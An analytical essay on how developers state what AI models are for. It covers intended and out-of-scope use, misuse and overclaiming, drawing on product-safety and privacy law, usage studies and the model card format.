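# Stating what an AI model is for: purpose statements, honest capability claims, and their effect on misuse and overclaiming

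## What it means to state what an AI model is for

A purpose statement is a maker's public account of what its product is for. Portable fire extinguishers carry an unusually compact one. OSHA's *Extinguisher Basics*, a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, gives the example of a dry-chemical extinguisher marked 1-A:10-BC. A stands for fires in wood, paper and cloth, B for flammable liquids, and C for live electrical equipment. The 1 means that the contents are equivalent to 1.25 gallons of water, and the 10 means that a non-expert should be able to put out ten square feet of burning liquid. A testing laboratory has to approve the extinguisher before it can carry the rating. Makers also mark which fires an extinguisher should not be used on. The City of Vacaville's *Fire Extinguishers*, a page for residents of the Californian city, describes a Type A extinguisher with a picture of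 an electrical cord and outlet crossed out. Water conducts electricity, so anyone who sprays it at a live fuse box risks electrocution.

Even a "multi-purpose" fire extinguisher has a limited number of purposes. It covers classes A, B and C, but not burning metals or deep-fat fryers. The list of classes can grow, but slowly. The US fire standard added a separate class for kitchen fires because vegetable oils in commercial fryers heat up quickly.

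A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and returns text, and that design does not tie it to a particular job. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses a definition of general-purpose AI that includes tasks nobody deliberately trained the system to do. Unlike the maker of a fire extinguisher, who knows before production starts which fires it is for, the developer of a language model learns some of its uses from users after building it.

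The French data-protection authority, CNIL, has tried to work out what developers who cannot foresee every application of a model could write as its purpose. Its guidance applies privacy law, so it concerns the purpose of using personal data for training, but the drafting problem is much the same. CNIL rejects "development of a generative AI model" as too vague. It accepts the development of a large language model that can answer questions, generate text such as emails and computer code, translate, summarise, correct and classify. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* presents this as a flexible reading of the rule for such developers. The accepted wording is odd as a label, though, because it lists what the model can do and leaves open what anyone should do with it. It covers summarising a patient's notes before surgery as well as summarising a novel.

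How general a model looks also depends on how finely one describes its use, as *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out. If the use is "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), a language model has one purpose. If every broad setting in which software is used counts as a use, a basic encryption routine is more general than a chatbot. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further and calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term, arguing that these systems answer any request and only someone who knows the context can tell whether the answer is any good. The paper underestimates what current models can do, but this observation is sound. A chatbot's bad answer can look exactly like a good one, so the failure is harder to notice than when someone throws water on burning oil.

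### The basic terms

The *intended purpose*, or intended use, of a model or product is what its developer says it is for, including the users and conditions the developer has in mind. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines intended use as use in line with the information that comes with a product or, where there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". That fallback works well enough for a ladder, but for a language model it would turn whatever most people do with it into the intended use.

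An *out-of-scope use* is one that the developer says it neither designed nor tested the model for. On a fire extinguisher, for example, a slashed-out plug marks electrical fires as out of scope. Such a use may still be legal and permitted. Prohibitions belong in an acceptable-use policy, the contract or licence terms that list what users may not do. Most uses of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks and go into many different products) are probably labelled neither intended nor out of scope, because the developer never mentioned them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) finds several competing names for these systems and no clear consensus.

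*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that the developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour. ISO/IEC includes the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities, and tells suppliers to design for what people predictably do, even when the supplier thinks they are using the product wrongly. A manufacturer with a narrow purpose statement must therefore still consider foreseeable uses outside it. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the EU's definition depends on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, does name the provider in defining intended purpose, so the objection is strongest where several companies stand between a model and its user.

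*Misuse* covers two different things. The first, mistaken use, is good-faith use of a model for something it does badly or that nobody tested. The standard example is a 2023 New York case, recounted by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer gains nothing by citing a case that the judge cannot find; these lawyers had relied on a text generator for work that needed a database. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material that courts around the world have issued since then, most of them concerning people representing themselves. His count does not give an error rate, but it shows that heavy publicity for the first case failed to end the practice.

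Malicious use is deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write ten thousand scam emails. The model may do this very well. Even the sceptical *AI Narrative Breakdown* lists mass-producing spam among the things language models are good for. The two kinds of misuse call for different remedies, because better information might have helped the lawyers but gives the fraudster no reason to stop.

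Foreseeable misuse can fall on either side of this division. According to a note in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry on *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Intentional misuse need not be malicious, as when someone knowingly uses a screwdriver to open a paint tin.

*Overclaiming* means describing a model as more capable, reliable or widely applicable than the evidence supports. Underclaiming is the reverse and also misleads, particularly when a developer plays down a dangerous ability.

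### Models, products, and who is responsible for which

A model is the trained core of an AI product and has no user interface of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, distinguishes models from systems, which combine a model with other components. A chatbot is a system in this sense. The same model might also be used in a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software, and each of these systems could have a purpose that the model lacks.

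The organisations involved need distinguishing too. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second adds a database of real judgments and sells the result as a legal research service, and a law firm subscribes. The first company is the model's developer. The law firm is a deployer, an organisation that puts someone else's model or system to use. The second company is in a way both, because it uses another firm's model and makes its own product. EU law calls the party that puts a model or system on the market the provider, and it calls this second company a "downstream provider".

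The middle company is often best placed to state a purpose. "Finding US case law for licensed attorneys" is narrow enough to test, whatever else the underlying model can do. CNIL also advises developers of general-purpose systems to remind those who use them to define the purpose of each deployment as precisely as possible. But many people use general-purpose products without a middle company. Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals reported using general-purpose AI tools at work. A person without a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has no deployer in between, since the EU definition excludes personal, non-professional use. People who use the general product directly have only the developer's own statement to inform them.

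### Naming, testing and describing

Advice to developers tends to group three separate duties together. For example, the strategies for stating intended use in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) include documenting the task and its limits, checking that the licence allows the use, and not overclaiming how far research results generalise. All of this is sensible, but a developer can do any one of these and neglect the others.

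A developer can state a model's purpose in one sentence. Testing the model against that purpose means measuring how well it does the job, with users and conditions similar to those the statement names, and may take months. The developer also has a duty to describe the model's abilities accurately in every claim, including claims about uses that no purpose statement mentions. This duty requires substantiation, which means having evidence good enough to support a claim before making it.

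US pesticide regulation distinguishes between stating what a product is for and claiming what it can do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets a manufacturer put "hospital use" on a label if the words only identify where the product is meant to be used and are not misleading. It treats "hospital strength" as an implied claim that the product works better than others. "Disinfectant" is also a claim about efficacy, but it is acceptable when data support it.

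An AI developer can meet some of these duties and fail others. One could name "answering clinicians' questions" as a purpose but test only on multiple-choice examinations. Another could publish careful test results for a bare model without naming any use. A third might name a purpose and test for it properly, then let its sales department promise that the product works on anything. The first two duties are still connected. The EU's AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under that definition a system with no purpose has no performance to measure. CNIL's accepted wording mixes the first duty with the third. It treats a list of abilities as a purpose, so a developer that follows it has started on the third duty but done little to meet the first.

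### How a purpose statement could change anything

Words on a label or in a model card (a short document that developers publish with a model) might affect outcomes in four ways. Pesticide labels in the United States work in all four, so they are a useful comparison for AI.

One way a purpose statement can work is by informing people, so that buyers choose a product that suits the job and users keep to the jobs it suits. People usually have this route in mind, but safety engineers trust it least. ISO/IEC's guide ranks information for users last among ways of reducing risk, after safer design and guards, because users may not follow it. Under the guide, manufacturers also may not offer information as a substitute for the other measures. For AI, the statement also has to reach the person typing, who then has to recognise that it covers their task. Information can reduce only mistaken use.

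A stated purpose can also determine what the developer must test. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* describes how the agency requires extensive data on health and environmental effects before it licenses a pesticide for sale, then makes sure the label turns the results into conditions on who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. The testing does some good even if shoppers never read the label, because a product that fails never reaches the shop. But the purpose must be specific, since "kills aphids on roses" implies an experiment, while "assists with a wide range of tasks" could imply thousands of experiments or none.

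Enforcement is another route. Every US pesticide label carries a sentence making it a violation of federal law to use the product in a way inconsistent with the labeling, and state and federal agencies enforce it. That sentence binds the user, but a purpose statement can also bind the maker if a court or regulator can compare the product with the statement and order a remedy. However, a developer that expects to be held to its words has a reason to choose vague ones.

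Finally, the statement may limit what the developer can claim in its own marketing. US law forbids selling a registered pesticide with claims that differ substantially from those in its registration. EPA's *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers* gives the example of a manufacturer whose data show that a sanitizer spray works against microbes not listed on its label. The manufacturer may not advertise this until the agency has seen the data and approved the claim. Most AI developers face no rule this strict, so their documentation and advertising can diverge unless somebody compares the two. The AI Act does, however, count promotional material as evidence of what a system is for.

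These routes give a way to judge whether a published statement succeeded in a particular case. The evidence is a sign that somebody acted differently because of it, such as a user picking another tool, a developer running a test it would otherwise have skipped, a fine or an order, or a company withdrawing or toning down an advertisement. Publication by itself is not evidence of success.

### Product safety and privacy law

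The idea has two ancestors, and they are easy to confuse because both use the word "purpose".

The closer one is product safety. The earlier edition of the international guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), already called for standards writers to consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse together, over the whole life of a product. EU consumer law is similar. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) define a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only minimal acceptable risk, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The Commission counts software as a product, names chatbots as an example, and includes risks to mental health. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the EU's AI Act took the notion of intended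 purpose from the same body of law, but the notion fits poorly with systems like ChatGPT that have no specific purpose.

The other ancestor is the set of privacy guidelines that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1980. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022) credits them with becoming the foundation of most national data-protection laws, although they were not the first statement of such principles. Their purpose-specification principle, which OECD (2013) kept when it revised the guidelines, requires an organisation to specify, before or when it collects personal data, why it is collecting them. Later uses must serve that purpose or a compatible one, and the organisation must specify each change of purpose. A companion principle forbids other uses without the person's consent or the authority of law.

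The principle of purpose specification concerns data, not products. It protects the people whose data is collected, so a model that gives dreadful legal advice would not violate it if the developer had collected and used the training data properly. The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), a submission on reforming Canada's privacy statute, nonetheless proposed widening the principle to cover disclosure of the "intended and concrete purposes of an AI system". It also records a difficulty others had raised, that designers building an AI system cannot identify all the purposes it may come to serve.

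## The argument for requiring a stated purpose, and the objections

The argument for requiring a stated purpose starts from the idea that a system can only work or fail at a particular task. If the developer names no task, no test result counts as a failure, and the developer can describe the system however it likes. Customers believe the description and use the system for jobs it does badly. The developer knows more than its customers about where the system fails, so it should state what the system is for and test it on that before release. The argument doesn't require a complete list of purposes, which nobody could write for a general-purpose model.

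Some of these steps are much stronger than others, and each has attracted an objection.

### Working means working at something

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) begins with people hurt by faulty software. Michigan's fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment-benefit cases. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues complain that debates about AI ethics tend to skip whether a product works and go straight to whether it is fair or explainable, even though a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

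They consider three definitions of "works" and find a problem with each. The first is fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a photograph of someone's face. The second is living up to the vendor's claims, but a vendor can write a specification too weak to solve the buyer's problem. The third is meeting the expectations of everyone affected, which is too broad because it takes in almost any ethical complaint. All three compare the product with something outside it (a use, a claim or an expectation), so the basic premise still holds whichever one a reader prefers.

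A developer can object that it is selling generality, since subscribers pay to avoid picking a separate tool for each job. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* calls the chatbot a "digital Swiss Army knife for everyday life". But the comparison also supports requiring a stated purpose, because a Swiss Army knife has a known set of blades and a buyer can try each one. A chatbot user who needs help choosing a health plan doesn't benefit from the model's excellent Portuguese.

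Still, the objection is partly right, because people value a chatbot's ability to attempt requests nobody has made before, which a knife lacks. A rule could require testing a model on its listed uses without destroying that value, as long as it didn't confine the model to those uses.

### Tests that nobody can fail

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres take the point about tasks furthest. Their 2024 paper argues against trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system that could match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task. Much of the paper traces that ambition to the eugenics movement, but their argument about testing does not depend on that history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but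 that no one can appropriately test an undefined system for safety. They also apply this argument to products already on sale, and Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, quotes them calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe".

An engineer's experience supports the same point. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who used to work on high-reliability systems, describes how engineers on those systems knew exactly what each subsystem should do in every situation they cared about. The essay contrasts this with telling an AGI to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did, a job for which nobody could write that kind of specification.

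Developers do test general-purpose models, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the broadest of these to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. One of the paper's main examples is GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding". Its makers collected about 30 suggestions from an informal survey of colleagues, dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, and ended up with eight or nine tasks, all in English. These tasks did not properly cover negation, among other things. Mistakes with negation matter in practice. Raji, Kumar and colleagues describe a language model in Google's search engine that could not handle it. When someone asked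 what to do during a seizure, the model returned a list of things not to do.

Testers also can't tell whether a benchmark score is good enough unless they know what task the model is for. Raji, Bender and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or better. Without a stated task, a company can present any high score as good news, as Microsoft did in 2021 when it called its DeBERTa model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, a milestone "toward general AI".

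The premise looks sound so far, but Gebru and Torres overstate it, because a model can fail some tests whatever it is for. For example, a tester can fail a model for reciting a stranger's medical records without knowing what the user wanted from it. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), a policy brief for EU lawmakers by Gebru, Hanna and colleagues from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere, depends on this point. It argues that general-purpose models carry risks such as hate speech and leaked personal data regardless of how anyone later adapts them, and that only changes to the model itself can deal with these risks. This supports testing models before anyone has named a use. Testers do need a named task to judge whether a model is reliable enough for someone to depend on.

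The paper's example of an undefined system is also less clear than it seems. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, recounts how Meta advertised a model called Galactica as able to "summarize academic papers, solve math problems" and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as eating crushed glass. But summarising academic papers is a testable task, and members of the public tested the model in under a week. The problem was overclaiming, because Meta advertised abilities that the model did not reliably have. It could have done the same with a product whose scope was clear.

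Naming a task does not guarantee a good test, either. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a model with a clear purpose, predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Raji, Kumar and colleagues report that when outside researchers checked the model, its risk estimates fitted other hospitals poorly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) predicts more such problems with general-purpose systems, because representative tests are hard to design and some faults only appear in real use. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) proposes what is at least a better starting point, which is to measure whether a system carries out tasks robustly instead of giving it artificial puzzles based on intuitions about intelligence.

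### Whether the uses are in fact unpredictable

The most common objection to requiring developers to name a model's uses is that users discover them after release. The history of GPT-3 gives this objection some support. OpenAI released the language model in June 2020 without an intended purpose, and Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, use it to illustrate how poorly such models fit the EU's notion of intended purpose.

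In 2020 a developer could fairly say it didn't know how people would use its model. Since then companies have studied what people type into their chatbots, and the results make that claim harder to accept. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT, using an automated method to protect privacy. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming made up a relatively small share.

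Data from elsewhere look broadly similar. *compar:IA* (2026) analyzes more than 175,000 conversations from a French government website where people can compare language models. Most involved learning, seeking advice, generating content or looking up information. People who asked about health mostly wanted advice. The site's visitors choose to try out models, so they may not be typical, but it would be odd if two such different groups used models in similar ways by chance.

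But these categories are too broad to serve as purposes. "Practical guidance" includes both a workout plan and help with algebra, and no single test covers both. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also criticizes large usage studies in general, because categories that stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations cannot show what people in a particular country are doing within each category.

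Use looks more varied when the categories are finer. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, into narrow work tasks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the company's figures for February 2026, when the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of conversations, down from 24% in an earlier sample. A developer that tested Claude thoroughly on those ten tasks would cover about one conversation in five. Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's. Computing and mathematics made up 35% of their conversations, so a developer could not just copy a competitor's list of common tasks.

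| Study | What it covers | Broad pattern | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Three topics, nearly 80% of conversations | Non-work use rose from 53% to over 70% |
| Anthropic's figures, as given in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* | Claude, February 2026 | Computing and mathematics, 35% | Top ten tasks fell from 24% to 19% |
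| *compar:IA* | French government website | Four types of use dominate | Visitors may choose unusual prompts |

The useful level of detail probably lies in between. Tutoring is a good candidate. United Nations University puts it at about 10% of ChatGPT messages, which at 2.5 billion messages a day is about 250 million. OpenAI can't regard such a common use as unforeseeable, and it is specific enough to test, for example by checking whether pupils who practise with the chatbot can later solve similar problems without it.

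Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations over the period of the study, so a list of uses written at launch would go out of date. But developers release new models often, and they can revise the list with each release using records from the last model. That uses emerge after release is therefore a poor reason not to write purpose statements, though it is a good reason to update them.

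This evidence has two more important gaps. Chatterji and colleagues studied the consumer product, so their figures leave out businesses that build ChatGPT's underlying models into their own software. How common a use is also says little about how dangerous it is. Questions about what to do during a seizure must be a tiny fraction of all messages, and a developer that tested only common uses would miss them. A sensible list would include some rare uses where a wrong answer could kill someone.

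### From untested claims to mistaken use

The argument also holds that untested claims lead people to use systems for things they do badly. Raji, Kumar and colleagues looked for evidence in a database of more than 800 AI controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused the harm, and sorted them by cause. Some systems had been given impossible tasks, some had engineering faults, and some failed once in real use. Other cases were failures of communication, in which someone had lied about what a product could do or sold it for a purpose it could not reliably serve.

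Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, is their most detailed example of bad communication. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software's default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%. The advice was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known about the recommendation.

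This is good evidence that sales material can cause mistaken use, but it also complicates the case for more documentation. Amazon had written down the right advice for police, but the advice had no effect because the product came with a different default setting, which the marketing repeated. Changing the default for police customers would have helped more than adding to the manual.

Most of the systems that Raji, Kumar and colleagues describe also had an obvious purpose, such as finding benefit fraud or recognising faces. Their cases are therefore much better evidence for testing than for requiring a stated purpose. A collection of reported failures also can't show how often AI products fail, because it leaves out the tools that work without controversy.

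Purpose statements can still help when they cover the conditions of use. Las Vegas police used face-recognition software to identify suspects, as its maker intended, but almost half of their searches in one year used unsuitable photographs, which made false matches more likely. Raji, Kumar and colleagues suggest that designers can prevent such use with instructions, warnings or error conditions. An error condition that rejects blurred photographs seems the best of these, consistent with ISO/IEC's ranking of safer design above information.

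Stating a model's purpose does not stop an attacker, because information can reduce only mistaken use. The best reply is to concede this and point out that developers can test for dangerous abilities and restrict access to them without a list of intended uses.

This limitation matters more than it used to. In 2022 Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that worries about the malicious use of language models tended to ignore how limited the models were, and that premature deployment was the more ordinary danger. Models have improved so much since then that malicious use can no longer be treated as a secondary concern. A regulator that relied on purpose statements alone would miss a large part of the problem.

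### What developers know, and what they tell customers

Under this argument, the duty falls on the developer, who knows most about the model. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues defend this position for general-purpose models in their brief. A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or find out what the developer left untested. The developer can do both, and is often a large company with money for evaluations.

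Developers reply that they cannot see what others do with their models. A firm that rents out a language model may not know that a customer has built it into software for screening job applicants, so it cannot test the model for that customer's applicants, local law or method of ranking candidates. Even the brief says it may be hard for anyone to imagine every use.

Both sides are right about what they know, so the duty divides fairly naturally between them. The developer can report how well the model extracts facts from a CV and where its accuracy drops. The company selling the screening software can test whether the whole product picks suitable people. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which companies, academics and civil-society groups drew up together, divides responsibility in a similar way. It recommends that developers document suggested uses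 and limitations for the businesses that build on their models, and it gives those businesses a crucial role in anticipating the risks of each deployment.

The claim that developers cannot see how their models are used is also weaker for some developers than for others. A company that hosts its own chatbot can analyse what people ask it. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares such studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together drew on about 2.2 million conversations. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has no such records and has to rely on what users choose to report.

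The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found no sign that customer demand was making developers disclose how reliable their models are, even though a business can refuse to buy without that information. It checked the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. Those terms date from 2023, and large customers may negotiate better ones, but a small business that accepted them had no promise it could enforce.

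### Boilerplate and liability

If a law required developers to name purposes, lawyers would write many of the lists, and the safest list for a company might be a very long one that nobody reads. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues draw a comparison with privacy notices, which are meant to inform people about how companies use their data, though most people learn very little from them. They expect the problem to be worse for general-purpose AI, because a model has more possible uses than a customer database. They also warn that narrow, standardised evaluations could become a "superficial checkbox exercise".

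The obvious way to guard against boilerplate is to require a test result for every entry on the list. A developer can write "suitable for legal research" without any testing, but needs an experiment to report an error rate beside it, which should keep the list short. A developer could still choose an easy test, so outsiders would need enough detail to repeat it. Documentation alone would not be enough, and the brief describes model cards as only one step in a broader evaluation.

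A short list also carries a risk, because a company can use a narrow purpose to avoid responsibility. In their brief, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues mainly objected to a clause in one draft of the EU's AI Act. The clause would have let a developer of general-purpose AI escape its obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people would misuse the system. A company could sell a model to everyone, write "not for medical or employment decisions" deep in the instructions and leave its customers with the liability. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues called this an escape clause that would discourage developers from checking anything.

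I find this more serious than the worry about long lists, since it would make purpose statements actively harmful.

The remedy is for a purpose statement to add to a developer's duties without removing any. Under product-safety law, manufacturers are already expected to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and Partnership on AI asks even developers of specialised models to test "foreseeable unintended use cases". Similarly, when goods are sold, American warranty law implies a promise that they are fit for their ordinary purposes, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues explain. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the law also implies a promise that the goods suit that purpose. What buyers ordinarily do with a product therefore matters as much as what the seller wrote. However, sellers often disclaim these promises, as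 the five AI developers did.

### The opposite mistake

A developer worried about overclaiming might understate what its models can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that AI researchers had been doing this for some time. One well-known 2017 experiment altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test in ways that fooled the leading models but not people. Researchers went on citing it as evidence about "current" systems, although the best model in the original experiment had scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the altered test and a 2019 model scored 69. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019.

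Bowman's practical worry is that researchers who understate what a system can do will lose credibility. Suppose they tell a company that its hiring software does not understand language, but the company can see that the software does what the company needs. The company will probably ignore them when they add, correctly, that the software discriminates. The same could happen with a list of out-of-scope uses. A user who reads that a model cannot do arithmetic, then sees it do arithmetic perfectly for a month, will learn to disregard the whole list, including its warning about drug doses.

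Later progress has strengthened Bowman's case. Bowman expected large effects on education, medicine and law over "many years or decades", and a tenth of the world's adults had started using ChatGPT less than four years after the paper appeared. It also weakens some of the evidence for requiring stated purposes. The failures that Raji, Kumar and colleagues collected date from 2012 to 2021, and anyone who cites the seizure answer as proof of what models get wrong today is underclaiming in Bowman's sense.

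Developers still need to state a model's limits accurately as models improve. People check a tool that is wrong half the time, but they probably check it less as it improves, so its remaining errors may do more damage. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the tester was trying to trick it. Developers could adopt the same rule for purpose statements. A warning such as "unreliable for drug doses" would then include the test date and the model version, and the developer would have to repeat the test or withdraw the warning when it released the next version.

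### Two different demands

People who call for stated purposes may be asking for either of two things. The weaker demand is that developers name a model's main uses, test it on them and publish the results. Users may still try other uses, knowing that nobody has tested the model on them. The stronger demand is that developers sell no model without a defined scope.

Gebru and Torres want something close to the stronger version. Jaiswal reports that they consider an "everything system" inherently unsafe and urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the related but milder argument that pursuing AGI gets in the way of choosing well-motivated research goals. Raji, Kumar and colleagues are closer to the weaker demand. Their minimum requirement for mass deployment is that a product's capabilities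 be adequately assessed and communicated, which a general-purpose model could in principle meet.

The weaker demand holds up fairly well against the objections. The usage studies show that developers can identify many major uses, and testing those uses doesn't restrict people who want the model for something else. Supporters of the demand can admit that it would leave most of the narrower tasks untested and do little about attackers.

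The stronger demand also assumes that the harm from unlisted uses outweighs their value. That may be true in medicine, where a mistake can kill, so health uses are a natural place to require testing first. It is much less plausible for drafting a wedding speech. The scope is also hard to define. If a list of abilities like the one CNIL accepts counts as a scope, the rule excludes almost nothing. But a scope narrow enough to test could exclude most of what people use a model for. A version of Claude limited to its ten most common tasks, for example, would have to turn away about four in five conversations.

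## Model cards, voluntary and required by law

The model card is already a standard form for meeting the weaker demand. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues including Raji and Gebru (2018), proposed that every released AI model come with a one- or two-page model card. Most of the group worked at Google. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, and it caught on.

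### The 2019 proposal

The proposed card has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type it is, and its licence |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change how well the model works |
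| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | Which data the developer tested the model on, and why |
| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can reveal it |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results, broken down by the factors above |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and attempts to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

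The intended-use section asks for the model's main uses, its main users (such as hobbyists or businesses) and the uses that are out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to consider what people might confuse the model with, and to suggest a better tool if there was one. In one of their sample entries, a developer limits a model to black-and-white images and directs anyone with colour photographs to a different model.

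"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also includes two completed cards, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card's intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding the cheerful shots in an album. It lists detecting emotions as out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs judged physical appearance, not feelings. This is a good out-of-scope entry because it gives the reason against a mistake that a sensible buyer could easily make, such as an employer using the smile detector to monitor staff morale.

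The other card covered a model that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The model's intended uses included supporting human moderators, but not moderating without them.

Mitchell and colleagues' template lets developers define uses "as broadly or narrowly" as they intend, so "labelling images" is an acceptable entry for a model built simply to label images. A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore fill in the intended-use section correctly and tell the reader almost nothing.

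Suppose a company releases Trattoria-1, an invented model that translates photographs of restaurant menus into English. A vague entry might read:

> Trattoria-1 is a versatile translation model for a wide range of personal and professional applications. Users should check that it suits their needs. It is not for illegal or harmful use.

A useful one might read:

> Trattoria-1 helps tourists decide what to order from menus in Italian, Spanish and Japanese. In our tests it translated 97% of dishes correctly from printed menus but only 71% from handwritten ones, so it's better to ask a waiter about anything on a chalkboard. It is not safe for checking allergens, because it left out a listed allergen in one dish out of forty.

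The first entry doesn't rule out anything a well-meaning person would try, while the second could keep a tourist with a nut allergy out of hospital. The second entry takes only a few seconds longer to read, but the company has to test the model on many dishes before writing it.

The useful entry also gives separate accuracy figures for printed and handwritten menus. If nine in ten of the test dishes came from printed menus, a single overall figure would be about 94%, which looks fine but hides the lower accuracy on handwriting. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break down their results for this reason, although they were mainly concerned with groups of people. They pointed out that engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

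"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups. Its example is a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in the factory, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

The smile detector's results show how breaking down errors by group can help someone choose a model. When the detector reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole than among women. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the detector might suit an app that looks for fun moments in photographs, where finding a smile matters more than noticing that there isn't one.

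A developer can't decide which breakdowns to publish without knowing what the model is for. Handwriting matters for a menu translator, while lighting and skin type matter for a face detector. The use also determines which errors matter most. In surveillance, the people watching may worry most about missed faces, while the people being watched worry about false matches. Developers therefore have a practical reason to write the intended-use section before they run the tests, though many probably write it afterwards.

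Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its author, and they also recommended outside audits.

### What developers write when nobody checks

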